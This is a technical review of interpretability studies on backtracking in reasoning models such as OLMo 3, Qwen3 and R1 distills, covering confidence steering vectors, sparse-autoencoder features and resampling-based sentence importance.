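Under the logit lens, the negative end of the commitment vector maps to words like "However" and "But", and in OLMo the positive end maps to the start of the marker that closes the trace. OLMo's confidence vector maps to "questionable" at one end and "flawless" at the other. One reading is that the commitment vector acts close to the choice of the next word, while the confidence vector changes something that feeds into that choice. That would explain the one-way transfer, since making "But" more likely need not change whatever normally leads to it. But in the distill the two best vectors come from the same layer,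 so depth alone can't explain why one would act before the other.

Cheng and colleagues also tested two duller explanations:

- **Position.** Confidence tends to rise through a trace, so the vector might only separate late proposals from early ones. When they matched the two groups for position, about 83% of the positional difference disappeared but the vector kept 89% of its effect on backtracking.
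- **Reading off the next word.** The question about confidence might just draw out how likely "Wait" is. But a vector built from high and low backtracking probability moved backtracking more than either of the others and hardly touched stated confidence.

The best layer for the confidence vector is 23 in OLMo 3 and 46 or 47 in Qwen3 and the R1 distill, which were both built on Qwen base models. The difference does not match which models were trained with reinforcement learning. With only three models this may be a coincidence, but the base model can matter as much as the training that follows it.

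### Effects on trace length and accuracy

When the team steered every token after a proposal instead of just one, they had to use weaker vectors because strong ones often ruined the output. For example, subtracting the confidence vector from Qwen3 at half strength lowered its accuracy by 41 points.

At the best usable strengths, adding confidence after a mid-trace proposal shortened the rest of the response by 1,906 tokens in OLMo, 618 in Qwen3 and 1,446 in the distill. Accuracy fell by 0.6 points at most. Subtracting confidence lengthened the responses by 3,472, 2,183 and 1,877 tokens, respectively.

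Accuracy changed little because adding confidence had two effects that roughly cancelled. Cheng and colleagues looked at wrong proposals on questions the model had shown it could get right. OLMo recovered in 16% of these cases without steering and in 11% with added confidence. When OLMo had a right proposal that it was at risk of abandoning, it ended up wrong in 7% of cases without steering and 4% with it. The distill showed the same pattern, and Qwen3, which had the weakest steering, hardly changed.

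The team also steered from the first token, at a strength of 0.1. Responses became 15.2% shorter in OLMo, 8.4% in Qwen3 and 20.0% in the distill, and accuracy fell by an average of 2.3, 0.4 and 1.2 points. OLMo's score on AIME 2026 dropped from 80.8% to 75.8%, but the set has only 30 problems, and the 95% interval for the change runs from −13.3 to +2.5 points. OLMo's average fall across the five sets is better supported, with an interval from −4.3 to −0.5 points.

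Cheng and colleagues suspect that early confidence makes the model skip important rechecks. When they started steering only after the first 5,000 tokens, OLMo's AIME score recovered to 79.2%. The distill's score fell from 60.8% to 58.3%, further below its unsteered 63.3%, so delaying the steering does not reliably help.

### Without steering, the distill is the odd one out

The results so far come from steered models. Cheng and colleagues also measured how strongly the confidence direction is present in ordinary traces, and whether its strength predicts which proposal will be the last. They projected the residual stream at each proposal onto the direction and computed the rank correlation between that projection and whether the proposal was final. A value of 0 means no relation, and the highest possible value was about 0.87 because "final" is a yes-or-no label.

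The correlation was 0.49 in OLMo 3, 0.64 in Qwen3 and 0.00 in the distill.

This is the only clear failure to recur in the study, and it is strange because the confidence vector had its largest total effect on backtracking in the distill, where its ordinary level does not predict when the model will stop. The commitment direction reached about 0.8 in all three models, which is unsurprising because the team built it to separate final proposals from earlier ones.

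The distill's projection still had a correlation of −0.46 with the probability of a backtracking word, compared with −0.68 in OLMo and −0.60 in Qwen3. If its rank correlation with "final" is zero, then final and earlier proposals have the same average rank, and all of the −0.46 must come from differences within the two groups. Perhaps the direction separates earlier proposals that lead to a "Wait" from those that don't.

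Cheng and colleagues note that the two models with the link were trained with RLVR, and they propose testing whether reinforcement learning strengthens the link. Such an effect is plausible because RLVR rewards a model for its own right answers, so a model that stops when its confidence is high should do well. SFT trains the distill to stop where R1 stopped, regardless of the distill's own activations at that point.

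But a comparison of two models with one can't establish this, and RLVR is far from the only difference:

- OLMo 3 also had DPO, and Qwen3 had a second round of SFT and general reinforcement learning.
- The three models have three different base models.
- OLMo imitated R1 too, since R1 wrote some of the traces in its SFT data, as *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) also notes. Imitating R1 evidently doesn't prevent the link, and OLMo's larger SFT set might even have helped to create it.
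- The best confidence vector came from AIME problems in OLMo and Qwen3 but from GSM8K's easy word problems in the distill. Vectors from different question sets had cosines of at least 0.85, so they are similar. Still, two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.85 can differ by a perpendicular part of length √(1 − 0.85²), or about 0.53.
- The team chose each vector and layer for steering, not for tracking what happens without it. Another layer of the distill might have given a different figure.

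The distill's stated confidence had a correlation of 0.22 with whether a proposal was final, not much below Qwen3's 0.26 and OLMo's 0.33. This suggests that the distill's confidence is linked to when it stops, but that the chosen direction doesn't capture the link.

Repeating the measurement on OLMo's checkpoints after SFT, DPO and RLVR could settle much of this. The DPO checkpoint should be included because later training stages can push in opposite directions. *AntiPaSTO* (2026) tested a different kind of steering, for honesty, on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 Think checkpoints. Its steering score fell from 4.2 after SFT to 1.2 after DPO, then rose to 6.4 after reinforcement learning. Confidence may not behave the same way. The RL-Zero models would also be useful to test. If the link between confidence and backtracking appeared in the version trained on mathematics, which had no SFT or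 DPO, reinforcement learning would be enough to produce it.

### Why a steering effect does not show unaided use

It is tempting to reason that if adding confidence stops backtracking, then confidence must be what stops it normally. That doesn't follow. How much a direction matters in ordinary traces depends on two things:

ordinary effect ≈ (effect per unit of push) × (ordinary variation along the direction)

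Steering measures how much a push along a direction changes behavior, but not how much of the ordinary variation in behavior the direction explains. In a hypothetical example, a push of 100 units changes the backtracking probability by 40 points, but the projection varies by only 2 units from one proposal to the next. If the effect is proportional, the direction accounts for less than 1 point of ordinary variation. The single-token pushes in this study were as long as the average residual stream vector.

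A correlation in unsteered traces shows that the direction varies with the behaviour, but the two could still have a common cause. *Characterizing Backtracking in CoT through Internal Probes and Surface-Level Features* found that probes on hidden states predicted backtracking in the next step better than surface features of the text did. This is good evidence that hidden states contain a sign of upcoming backtracking, but not that whatever the probes detect causes it.

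Cheng and colleagues accept this limit. They also noticed that traces sometimes end in resignation, with the model remarking on how long it has already taken, so a model can commit to an answer without being confident in it.

A more direct test is to remove the part of the activations that already lies along a direction. If backtracking then falls, the model was probably relying on that part or on something that overlaps with it. This study instead subtracted a fixed vector, which can push the activations past zero and far outside their usual range. *Backtracking is Decorative* reports that removing an internal signal cut backtracking roughly in half in several model families.

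### Steering QwQ, smaller Qwen3 models and gpt-oss

Other teams have steered more models, usually to save tokens, and their results are messier. In *ReflCtrl*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025) steered with a difference of means between steps with and without phrases such as "wait" and "let me check". Their "reflection" is broader than backtracking because it includes any recheck. They steered only at the start of each step, in two R1 distills and QwQ-32B.

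The vector worked in QwQ, which was trained with its own reinforcement learning. Suppressing reflection cut its tokens on GSM8K by 32.4% with almost no loss of accuracy, and also reduced the number of reflective steps. The same setting cut tokens by 43.2% in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen distill and 48.5% in the Llama distill. Promoting reflection lengthened QwQ's responses by 52%, and those of the distills by 185% and 124%. QwQ seems less responsive to steering, but the vectors differ in magnitude between models, so the same setting may not steer each model equally strongly.

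Yan and colleagues also used projections onto their direction to predict whether the final answer was right. The predictions scored 0.85 in the Qwen distill, 0.77 in the Llama distill and 0.56 in QwQ, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their abstract calls the direction "strongly predictive of answer correctness", which is fair for the distills but not for QwQ.

This fits poorly with the idea that reinforcement learning ties confidence to behaviour, since the internal signal is informative in the distills and almost useless in the model with reinforcement learning. The two studies don't flatly contradict each other, because one measures correctness at the end of a trace and the other measures stopping at a proposal. QwQ gets only about 46 of the 1,319 GSM8K test questions wrong, which makes its errors hard to predict, but the signal predicts correctness far better in the Qwen distill,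 which gets only about 64 wrong. In the Llama distill, next-token probabilities were more spread out just before reflective steps than before other steps, so at least one distill shows some unaided link between uncertainty and rechecking.

Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection Steering*, used removal. They took a difference of means between reflective and other positions, d, and stripped out the part that pointed along the average activation, which all reasoning shares. At each token they then removed a share r of whatever lay along d, scaled to length 1:

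h′ = h − r (d · h) d

In Qwen3-30B-A3B, removing 30% of the model's activity along this direction at 14 chosen layers cut tokens on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 21.8% and left accuracy almost unchanged. Removing all of it cut tokens by 26.5% and lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. So the model's ordinary activity along this direction seems to lengthen its traces, but about three quarters of the length remains without it. The cut was 26.4% in QwQ and only 6.6% in Qwen3-8B, where two of 34 candidate layers passed the team's checks.

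Hu and colleagues also reran Yan's method. It shortened traces on MATH-500 by 18.6% in QwQ and 13.9% in Qwen3-30B-A3B, but lengthened them by 2.4% in Qwen3-8B. Both Qwen3 models are distills, so distillation alone doesn't explain the difference between them. Jiang and colleagues changed Qwen3-8B's backtracking with their value axis, so the model can be steered. The most likely cause is that Hu and colleagues used the default setting rather than tuning it for each model.

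Without steering, QwQ scored 75.6% on MATH-500 in their tests, while Yan and colleagues measured 93.1% with traces of similar length. The two teams may have extracted or marked the answers differently. The token savings may well be sound, but their accuracy figures for QwQ are somewhat doubtful.

Only one comparable result exists for gpt-oss. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time*, trained a probe on every attention head to recognise steps containing words such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". In the heads with the best probes, they removed the activation's component along the average activation for such steps, while keeping its overall size the same. This shortened gpt-oss-20b's average response by 23% on AIME 2025 and 8% on the 2022 to 2024 exams, without reducing accuracy.

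That is encouraging, but a shorter response does not necessarily mean less backtracking. Zhang and colleagues report steering's effect on the number of steps only for the smallest R1 distill, where changing the heads with the worst probes made little difference. They reported savings of about 9% for Qwen3-30B on AIME problems, but when Hu and colleagues reran the method on Qwen3-30B-A3B, it made the traces on MATH-500 8% longer.

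## Whether backtracking improves answers, and how much the base model already has

Cheng and colleagues found that steering with their confidence direction can sharply reduce backtracking with little loss of accuracy. This is surprising if reasoning models catch their mistakes by backtracking. When DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, "wait" and similar words became more common as the scores rose, so the checking may have caused some of the improvement. If it didn't, a backtracking direction that recurs in every model family would help explain why traces are long, but not why the answers are good.

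Researchers also disagree about whether these mechanisms come from the base model or from fine-tuning. Base models all learn from broadly similar text, so mechanisms they already contain should appear in most reasoning models, while those added by one developer's fine-tuning may not.

### Early evidence for and against

The best-known early evidence that rechecking helps is *s1*, which Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues released in January 2025. When their model was about to end its trace, they could make it continue by blocking the end marker and appending "Wait". The model often then checked its answer, and sometimes it corrected itself. Ward and colleagues cite *s1* for the claim that backtracking accounts for a substantial part of the accuracy gap between base models and reasoning models.

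Forcing a model to write "Wait" can't quite establish whether backtracking improves answers. It adds a recheck and more reasoning at the same time, so either could explain a better score. The forced rechecks may also be more or less useful than the ones the model makes unprompted.

A few months later, the Kempner Institute's *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* reported a result less favorable to backtracking in very small models. The models solved Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. One model with 17 million parameters learned from 500,000 puzzles written out as a depth-first search, which follows one line to a dead end and then returns to an earlier choice. Another model of the same size learned only from correct solutions. At test time, the first model wrote long search traces, while the second made many separate attempts and the researchers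 kept the best one. With equal computing power, the model that never backtracked did better.

The full paper, *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025), adds that training on detailed search traces made the model wordy and less likely to work things out without writing them down. With reinforcement learning using GRPO, the algorithm behind R1, the backtracking model found new search strategies and improved substantially, whereas the direct model got better at single attempts and worse at parallel ones. The benefit of backtracking therefore depended on how the model had learned it, and imitating existing search traces worked less well than reinforcement learning. These are tiny models solving puzzles, but the result is a reason to be careful with findings from R1 distills, which also learned by imitation.

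The most favourable results come from an unusual kind of model that reasons in hidden vectors instead of text. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) tracked which answer such a model favoured at each step. It counted a reversal when the model favoured one answer for at least three steps, later favoured another for at least three, and finished on the second. Reversals occurred in about 32% of cases, and accuracy was 34% higher in those cases than in the rest. In 72% of reversals, the model abandoned the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, against 25% expected by chance.

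The paper concludes that the model is more accurate because it revises. The 72% figure makes this plausible, since it suggests that the model is rejecting a superficially attractive answer. But these figures are correlations, and the questions on which the model reverses itself may differ from the others. Only 52% of the reversals ended at the right answer.

### Removing half of the backtracking

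*Backtracking is Decorative* offers stronger evidence because it intervenes on the models' internal signals. In models trained with reinforcement learning, it finds that the decision to change course comes before the model writes "Wait" or "Actually". Removing the signal behind that decision roughly halved the rate of backtracking, but the models got the right answer as often as before. This held in several model families and on both mathematical and non-mathematical reasoning. The paper concludes that backtracking is not part of how reinforcement learning improves reasoning.

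The intervention left half of the backtracks in place, and those could include the ones the model needs. For example, a trace might have ten backtracks, two of which catch a real error. Removing five of the other eight wouldn't change accuracy, even though the model would fail without the two that catch errors. The experiment shows that models can do without much of their backtracking, which is a weaker claim than the one in the title.

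Some evidence suggests that the useful backtracks could survive. In most of the traces that Cheng and colleagues studied, the answer never changed, so many of the rechecks could be removed without affecting it. Backtracks also come in runs. *Characterizing Backtracking in CoT through Internal Probes and Surface-Level Features* found them in only 3 to 10% of reasoning chunks, but one backtrack made another nearby much more likely. Cutting these runs short could halve the number of backtracks while keeping the first one in each run.

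The earliest backtracks in a trace may well be the useful ones. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, labelled the severity of backtracks in 6,000 Qwen3-8B traces on AIME problems. Early, isolated repairs were often compatible with a correct solution. Wrong traces more often had moderate to severe backtracks that persisted and clustered late. The same pattern appeared in other combinations of model and subject. They used this pattern to decide when to abandon a trace, based only on the text so far. At shallow and intermediate depths, this worked better than filtering by a fixed length.

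Late clusters of backtracks are probably at least partly a symptom of the model being stuck on a hard problem. A stuck model will both backtrack a lot and get the answer wrong, so suppressing the late backtracks might save tokens without correcting the answer.

The effect on accuracy could also be too small to detect. Only about 13% of the traces in Cheng's study contained more than one distinct answer. If backtracking turned a wrong answer into a right one in a third of those, it would add about 4 points of accuracy, and removing half of it at random would lower accuracy by about 2 points. On a test of 500 questions with a score of 80%, the standard error is about 1.8 points, so a loss of that size could easily go undetected in a single run. This calculation leaves out backtracks in the middle of a derivation, before the model has proposed any answer, and those might matter more.

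An unchanged average can also hide changes in both directions, as it did when Cheng and colleagues added confidence in OLMo 3. In that experiment, the model recovered from wrong proposals less often, which is the best sign so far that some backtracking improves answers. Repeating the removal experiment and tracking individual questions would be more informative than the overall score alone.

"Decorative" has a second meaning in this literature. Zhao, Sun and colleagues use it for a step that a model writes but doesn't use in its internal reasoning. They found that even self-checks can be decorative in this sense. They also identified a "TrueThinking" direction. Pushing a step's hidden states along it made the model rely on the step more, and pushing them the other way made the model rely on it less. A recheck that confirms a correct answer could be used in the model's reasoning and still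 have no effect on accuracy, so it would be decorative only in the first sense.

Khullar and Panda argue in *Reasoning Models Reason Inefficiently* that backtracking can help a model reach the right answer, but that the traces contain more than the task needs and can be compressed. This intermediate view fits the evidence better than calling backtracking either essential or useless.

### A circuit with one missing part

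*Backtracking is Decorative* gives the most detailed account of where the backtracking circuit comes from, though only for a single model. It divides the circuit into four parts: a sensor, an evaluator of whether the reasoning is going well, a gate that combines the two, and an actuator that writes "Wait". The base model already has the sensor, the evaluator and the actuator, and reinforcement learning adds the gate.

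The gate is diffuse. Interventions that change the residual stream along many directions at once could recover it, but steering along a few could not. The way the sensor and evaluator combine varies by subject, and a framework fixed in advance correctly predicted the gate's sign in every subject tested.

This would explain why the steering vector that Ward and colleagues took from base Llama made the distilled model backtrack but had no effect in the base model. Base Llama would have the signal but lack the connection that acts on it. However, the distilled model got its connection from SFT on R1's traces, while the circuit comes from a model trained with reinforcement learning, so the similarity between the two results may be superficial.

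### Rebuilding reasoning models from their bases

Venhoff and colleagues approach the same dispute through performance. Their hybrid, a base model steered towards the kinds of step a reasoning model would take, gained almost nothing in base Llama. The measure is

recovery = (hybrid score − base score) / (reasoning model's score − base score)

The first version of the study, from October 2025, covered three base models and four reasoning models, and reported a recovery of up to 91% with 12% of tokens steered. The version published at ICML 2026 covers nine pairs of base and reasoning models, and its results are much more divided. Four of the reasoning models are R1 distills, and four are Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) models, which were trained with reinforcement learning directly from Qwen2.5 base models, without SFT. The ninth, QwQ-32B, was trained with both SFT and reinforcement learning.

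The average recovery was about 76% for the ORZ models and 11% for the distills. The 11% matches the distills' average on GSM8K and MATH-500. Including the third set of problems, a held-out selection of competition mathematics, brings it down to about 8%. The fairest comparison is among the three largest models, since all of them started from Qwen2.5-32B:

| Reasoning model | Training | Recovery, GSM8K | Recovery, MATH-500 | Recovery, held-out mathematics | Tokens steered |
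|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-32B | RL only | 94% | 60% | 49% | 12% |
| R1 distill, 32B | SFT only | 32% | 15% | 13% | 23–24% |
| QwQ-32B | SFT, then RL | 29% | 14% | 16% | 22–29% |

Venhoff and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning, unlike SFT on another model's traces, mainly teaches a model when to use abilities its base already has. QwQ's result is close to the distill's. It matters more than one row usually would because R1, the two largest Qwen3 models and OLMo 3 Think, like QwQ, had SFT before reinforcement learning.

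The controls are good. In ORZ-1.5B and ORZ-32B, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap on GSM8K and MATH-500. Choosing the kind of step at random reduced this to 20–28%, and replacing the vectors with random ones of the same length made the base models perform worse than with no steering. Steering at random positions eliminated the small model's gains and reduced the large model's recovery to 28% of the gap.

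The source of the recovered performance is less clear. The hybrid steers the base model whenever the two models disagree about the next token, including when the base model is about to write a wrong digit. Steering at that point could fix an arithmetic error without involving any general rule for when to reason in a certain way. In ORZ-32B, the most common steered steps were calculations. The prompts also differ. The base model gets a bare question-and-answer prompt, while the reasoning model is told to reason step by step, so some of the gap between them may come from showing the working instead of answering quickly.

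The distills may do badly for a related reason. In the 14-billion-parameter distill, 82% of the steered positions on MATH-500 belonged to "Problem Restatement", and another 17% to markers such as "Hmm" and "Let me think". Pushing a base model to restate the question as R1 does is unlikely to improve its mathematics much. The low recovery could mean that SFT installed something new, or that this method mostly copied a style.

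### Features that appear only after reasoning training

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, looked for the machinery with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that learns to describe each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. If x is the activation, x̂ the reconstruction, fᵢ the strength of feature i and dᵢ its direction, training minimises

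‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises every active feature. Ideally, each feature then stands for something a person can recognise. Their autoencoder had 65,536 features at layer 19 of the Llama distill of R1, with about 85 active on an average token.

To find features involved in reasoning, they picked ten words, like "perhaps" and "alternatively", that appear far more often in R1's output than in written solutions. They ranked features by how strongly they respond around those words, from two tokens before to three after. They then inspected the top 200 by hand and kept 46 that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

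Amplifying some of these features improved the distilled model's scores, which bears on the earlier dispute about usefulness. The best one raised the 2024 AIME score from 53.3% to 66.7%, or four more problems out of 30, but it was among the most promising features in a larger set. Most of those were chosen by their MATH-500 scores, so the gains on MATH-500 are probably too high as well.

The 2.2-point gain and the 20.5% longer traces reported in the abstract come from different features. The feature with the 2.2-point gain made traces about 5% longer, while the one that made them 20.5% longer gained only 0.8 points. The feature that did best on AIME made traces slightly shorter, so the features' effect on accuracy isn't simply due to more rechecking.

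Galichin and colleagues then asked when the features appear. They trained an autoencoder on base Llama with ordinary text, then continued training it with the distilled model, with reasoning traces, or with both. They counted a feature as present if the new dictionary contained a direction whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7.

| Model the autoencoder reads | Text it reads | Share of the 46 features present |
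|---|---|---|
| Base Llama | Ordinary text | 0% |
| Distill | Ordinary text | 0% |
| Base Llama | Reasoning traces | 4% |
| Distill | Reasoning traces | 51% or 60%, depending on the order of training |

They conclude that most of the features emerge only after reasoning training. The second row is a problem for the simplest version of that claim. The team found these features in the distill, yet an autoencoder recovered none of them from the distill on ordinary text. A score of zero can mean that the text didn't activate the features, so the zero for base Llama on ordinary text doesn't show whether that model has them.

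The useful comparison is between 4% and 51 or 60%, where both models were given reasoning traces. The difference is large, but the autoencoders in the last row also had an extra round of training. The results also depend on the threshold. The two backtracking vectors that Ward and colleagues took from this pair of models had a cosine of about 0.74, so they would only just have counted as the same. Galichin and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold may miss a feature that rotated during fine-tuning.

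### Do the results conflict?

The papers conflict less than their titles suggest. On the Llama pair, the failed hybrid and the missing features both suggest that the distill has things base Llama lacks. Ward's vector seems to contradict this because it comes from base Llama, but the methods explain much of the conflict. A difference of means picks up any consistent difference between two sets of tokens, however faint. Training penalizes a sparse autoencoder for each feature it uses, so it is unlikely to give one to a faint signal. Base Llama could carry a weak signal that a change of course is coming, and the distill could amplify it enough for it to get its own feature.

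The two studies also looked in different places. Ward's vector came from an earlier layer and from tokens well before the backtracking, while Galichin's features respond close to the words themselves. Later layers are closer to the choice of words, so imitation of R1 would probably show most clearly there. But results also depend on how the features are found, since the crosscoder that Troitskii and colleagues trained on this pair of models found many "wait" features that the two share.

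For other families, the best comparison comes from the nine reasoning models that Venhoff and colleagues studied. They sorted each model's sentences into types using small autoencoders, and the final autoencoders had only 5 to 15 features each. The features were fairly stable. When they retrained one of the ORZ-7B autoencoders with different random seeds, about 93% of the features matched. The distills with 1.5, 8 and 32 billion parameters each have a feature for rechecking, with labels such as "Self-Checking" and "Reevaluation Signals". QwQ has one labeled "Meta-Cognitive Check-ins". The three smaller ORZ models have features for calculating, planning and stating answers, but none for backtracking or checking.

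So the models that a base model can imitate best mostly show very little backtracking. The 76% average is evidence that base models can already calculate and plan, but not that they can already backtrack. The smaller ORZ models may still backtrack occasionally, because a dictionary of ten features could easily miss a behaviour that occurs in a few percent of sentences.

The test also left little room for it, because all the models had a limit of 2,048 tokens. The unsteered Llama distill averaged about 3,900 thinking tokens on MATH-500 in tests by Galichin and colleagues. It is hard to see how the same distill scored 94.0% on those problems within the limit, as Venhoff and colleagues report.

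One of the paper's worked examples does show a base model rechecking. With steering from ORZ-32B, Qwen2.5-32B first estimated the maximum in an algebra problem as 1, remarked that this seemed too low, tried specific values and reached the correct answer, 17. Without steering, it got the problem wrong. The steering vectors pushed it towards six kinds of step, including calculation and generating candidate answers, but none of them was checking.

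## Which sentences matter in an R1 distill of Qwen

Researchers have to test single sentences to learn whether a particular recheck prevented a wrong answer, because removing half of a model's backtracks shows only their combined effect on its score. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) replaced sentences one at a time, had the model finish the trace many times from each replacement, and measured how the final answers changed. They call the sentences with outsized influence thought anchors. Their paper is the main source for the claim that a few sentences in a trace largely determine the answer.

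"Thought Anchors" used the 14-billion-parameter Qwen distill of R1. The model attempted each of 1,000 competition problems from the MATH dataset ten times, and the study selected ten problems that it solved between 25 and 75% of the time. For each problem, the study kept one trace that ended in the right answer and one that ended in a wrong answer. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences, or about 4,200 tokens, so running 100 rollouts at each sentence took almost 300,000 rollouts for only ten problems.

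### Eight types of sentence

GPT-4o sorted the sentences into eight types, adapted from the labels that Venhoff and colleagues used in their steering study. The examples below, except the last, come from a trace about how many binary digits (bits) the base-16 number 66666 has.

| Type | Example | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Problem setup | Restating the question | 2.4% |
| Plan generation | "Let me compute each term" | 15.5% |
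| Fact retrieval | Recalling that a base-16 digit is four bits | 20.1% |
| Active computation | "So, 6×65536=393216" | 32.7% |
| Uncertainty management | "There's a discrepancy here." | 14.0% |
| Result consolidation | Stating that the number is 419,430 in decimal | Part of the remaining 15% |
| Self-checking | "Wait, let me check my calculations again." | Part of the remaining 15% |
| Final answer emission | "Therefore, the answer is" | 0.7% |

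The sentence types do not cleanly separate backtracking from other steps, so a result about uncertainty management is not quite a result about backtracking. "Hmm, let's see" counts as uncertainty management, although it is the second sentence of the trace and there is nothing yet to backtrack from. "Wait, let me check my calculations again" counts as self-checking, and a sentence that begins "Alternatively, maybe I can" counts as planning.

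### From forced answers to resampling

An older way to score a sentence is to interrupt the model. Bogdan and colleagues cut the trace after each sentence, added the words "Therefore, the final answer is" and an open answer box, and sampled 100 answers. The forced-answer importance of a sentence is the difference between the answers just before it and the answers just after it. They measured that difference with the KL divergence, where P(a) and Q(a) are the shares of answer a in the two sets:

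D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) log(P(a) / Q(a))

The divergence is 0 when the two sets of answers match and grows as they differ more. For example, if there were only two possible answers, and 30% of the answers were right before a sentence and 80% after it, the divergence would be about 0.58. It is never negative, so a sentence that makes right answers less common can score as high as one that makes them more common.

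By this measure, active computation sentences matter most. This is unsurprising, because an interrupted model can use only what it has already written or can work out on the spot, and a calculation gives it a new number, unlike a plan. But the model might have written that calculation in every rollout anyway, in which case the decision that determined the outcome came earlier.

Resampling avoids the problem by letting the model finish. Let Aᵢ be the final answers from 100 rollouts that start just after sentence i, and A′ᵢ the answers from 100 that start just before it, so that the model has to write a new sentence Tᵢ in place of the original Sᵢ. Then

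resampling importance = D_KL[p(A′ᵢ) ‖ p(Aᵢ)]

Now a plan gets credit for the calculations that follow from it. But the new sentence often repeats the old one. If 90 of the 100 rollouts begin by repeating the same multiplication, the comparison provides little information about what happens without that step.

Counterfactual importance also filters rollouts by meaning. A small language model turns each sentence into a vector, and a rollout counts as different only if its new sentence has a cosine similarity below 0.8 to the original. This threshold is the median similarity across all pairs of original and replacement sentences.

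counterfactual importance = D_KL[p(A′ᵢ | Tᵢ differs in meaning from Sᵢ) ‖ p(Aᵢ)]

The ranking now changes, with plan generation and uncertainty management scoring higher than computation and fact retrieval. Problem setup scores moderately high, self-checking scores lower, and final answers score lowest.

The change makes sense because once the model has decided to convert a number to decimal, the multiplications are nearly inevitable, and replacing one with a different sentence probably just delays that multiplication. The plan was less certain, since the model changed the meaning much more often when it rewrote a planning or uncertainty sentence than when it rewrote a computation.

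Computations therefore leave fewer usable rollouts, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that scores based on fewer than about ten are unreliable. But the shortage probably doesn't explain the low scores for computation, because sampling noise tends to raise KL divergence.

A more serious weakness is that the filter may discard the rollouts in which the model made an arithmetic error, because a small embedding model will probably treat "6×256=1536" and "6×256=1546" as nearly the same sentence. The low score for computation means that skipping or postponing a calculation rarely changes the answer, but it doesn't show that calculation errors are harmless.

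Replaced content can also reappear later in the rollout. *Thought Branches* (2025) proposes a stricter measure that keeps a sentence's content out of the whole trace.

### How many bits are in 66666?

The right answer is 19. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four bits, so the quick answer is 5 × 4 = 20, but the first digit, 6, is 0110 in binary, and its leading zero doesn't count.

In the trace that Bogdan and colleagues work through, the model first arrives at 20. The share of rollouts that end in the right answer falls from sentence 6 to sentence 12 (numbering from 0). It jumps at sentence 13, which begins "Alternatively, maybe I can calculate the value" and proposes converting the number to decimal and counting the bits from there. No other sentence in the trace has a higher counterfactual importance.

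Sentence 13 starts a calculation that takes another 28 sentences. The model works out that the number is 419,430, which lies between 2¹⁸ (262,144) and 2¹⁹ (524,288) and so needs 19 bits. Forcing an answer at sentence 13 leaves out this calculation, and the only answer in the trace by then is 20.

The paper lists five sentences that the model wrote in place of sentence 13. Two led to the right answer, but one of those proposed converting to decimal, just as sentence 13 does. Without the filter, rollouts like that one would make sentence 13 look less important than it is. Another alternative noted that the first digit, 6, is 0110 in binary, which is the fact the model needed, but that rollout still ended in a wrong answer.

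This looks like a change of course that rescued an answer, which bears on the dispute over backtracking's value.

Sentence 13 didn't settle everything, though. At sentence 42 the model notices that 19 conflicts with its earlier 20. It redoes the arithmetic, suggests at sentence 66 that leading zeros don't count, and then wavers for several more sentences. The rollouts didn't all end in the right answer until after sentence 73. Bogdan and Macar therefore overstate the effect of sentence 13 when they write in their Alignment Forum summary that it determines the contents of every later sentence.

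A wrong trace from the same study shows doubt doing much less good. The problem asks how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs for page numbers 1 to 488. The model counts 187 and 98, subtracts to get 89, and remarks that this "seems quite a large difference". To see what the remark did, Bogdan and colleagues used a measure for pairs of sentences:

importance(i → j) = P(j appears when i stays) − P(j appears when a different sentence replaces i)

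A close paraphrase of sentence j counts as an appearance. The remark raised the chance of each of five later doubts and checks by 0.25 to 0.32. The right answer is 90. The model had counted 48 fours in the units place, but there are 49. The later checks that the paper quotes in detail recounted the fours in the hundreds and tens places, where the counts were already right.

### How few is "a few"?

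The choice of problems guarantees that something in the trace will matter. If the model gets a problem right half the time, its chance of success starts at 0.5 and must end at 0 or 1. Averaged over many traces, the squared changes in this chance from one sentence to the next must add up to 0.25. Changes of about 4 percentage points at each of 144 sentences would produce that total, as would a single change of 50 points.

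The claim that a few sentences are decisive means that real traces look more like the second case. The published accuracy curves do have sharp spikes and dips. But with 100 rollouts per position, the change between neighbouring sentences has a standard error of about 7 points when the success rate is near half, so the study could not have detected a drift of 4 points even if such drift caused much of the movement. The paper's main results are also averages for each type of sentence, so they don't show how many sentences it takes to settle a typical answer.

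On a problem that the model always gets right, no sentence can have counterfactual importance, since every replacement leads to the same answer. The finding is therefore about problems that the model solves only some of the time.

The importance of planning may also be particular to mathematics. JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz applied the method to invented criminal cases in *understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes*, a five-day course project. They used the 70-billion-parameter Llama distill and 18 cases on which its verdict varied between samples. Some sentences again strongly affected the verdict, but these were mostly fact retrieval. This may partly be because fact retrieval was very common in the traces. The project is small, but until someone tests more subjects, the finding that planning sentences matter most seems limited to competition problems.

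### Heads that focus on a few sentences

Resampling needs no access to the weights, only the ability to restart the model from the middle of its trace. Bogdan and colleagues also looked inside the model for attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences. They call these receiver heads, and found them like this:

1. For each head, average the attention weights between the tokens of every pair of sentences.
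2. For each sentence, average the attention it gets from later sentences, leaving out its nearest neighbours.
3. Measure how uneven these averages are across the trace with their kurtosis, and average that over the traces.

Kurtosis is the mean of ((x − mean) / standard deviation)⁴. It would be 1 if 50 of 100 sentences shared a head's attention equally and the rest got none, and about 98 if a single sentence got all of it.

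Heads that scored high on half of the problems tended to score high on the other half (r = .67), so a head's score is fairly stable across problems. The 16 highest-scoring heads also attended to much the same sentences, with an average correlation of .60. The average for randomly chosen heads was .45, so much of that agreement is not specific to receiver heads.

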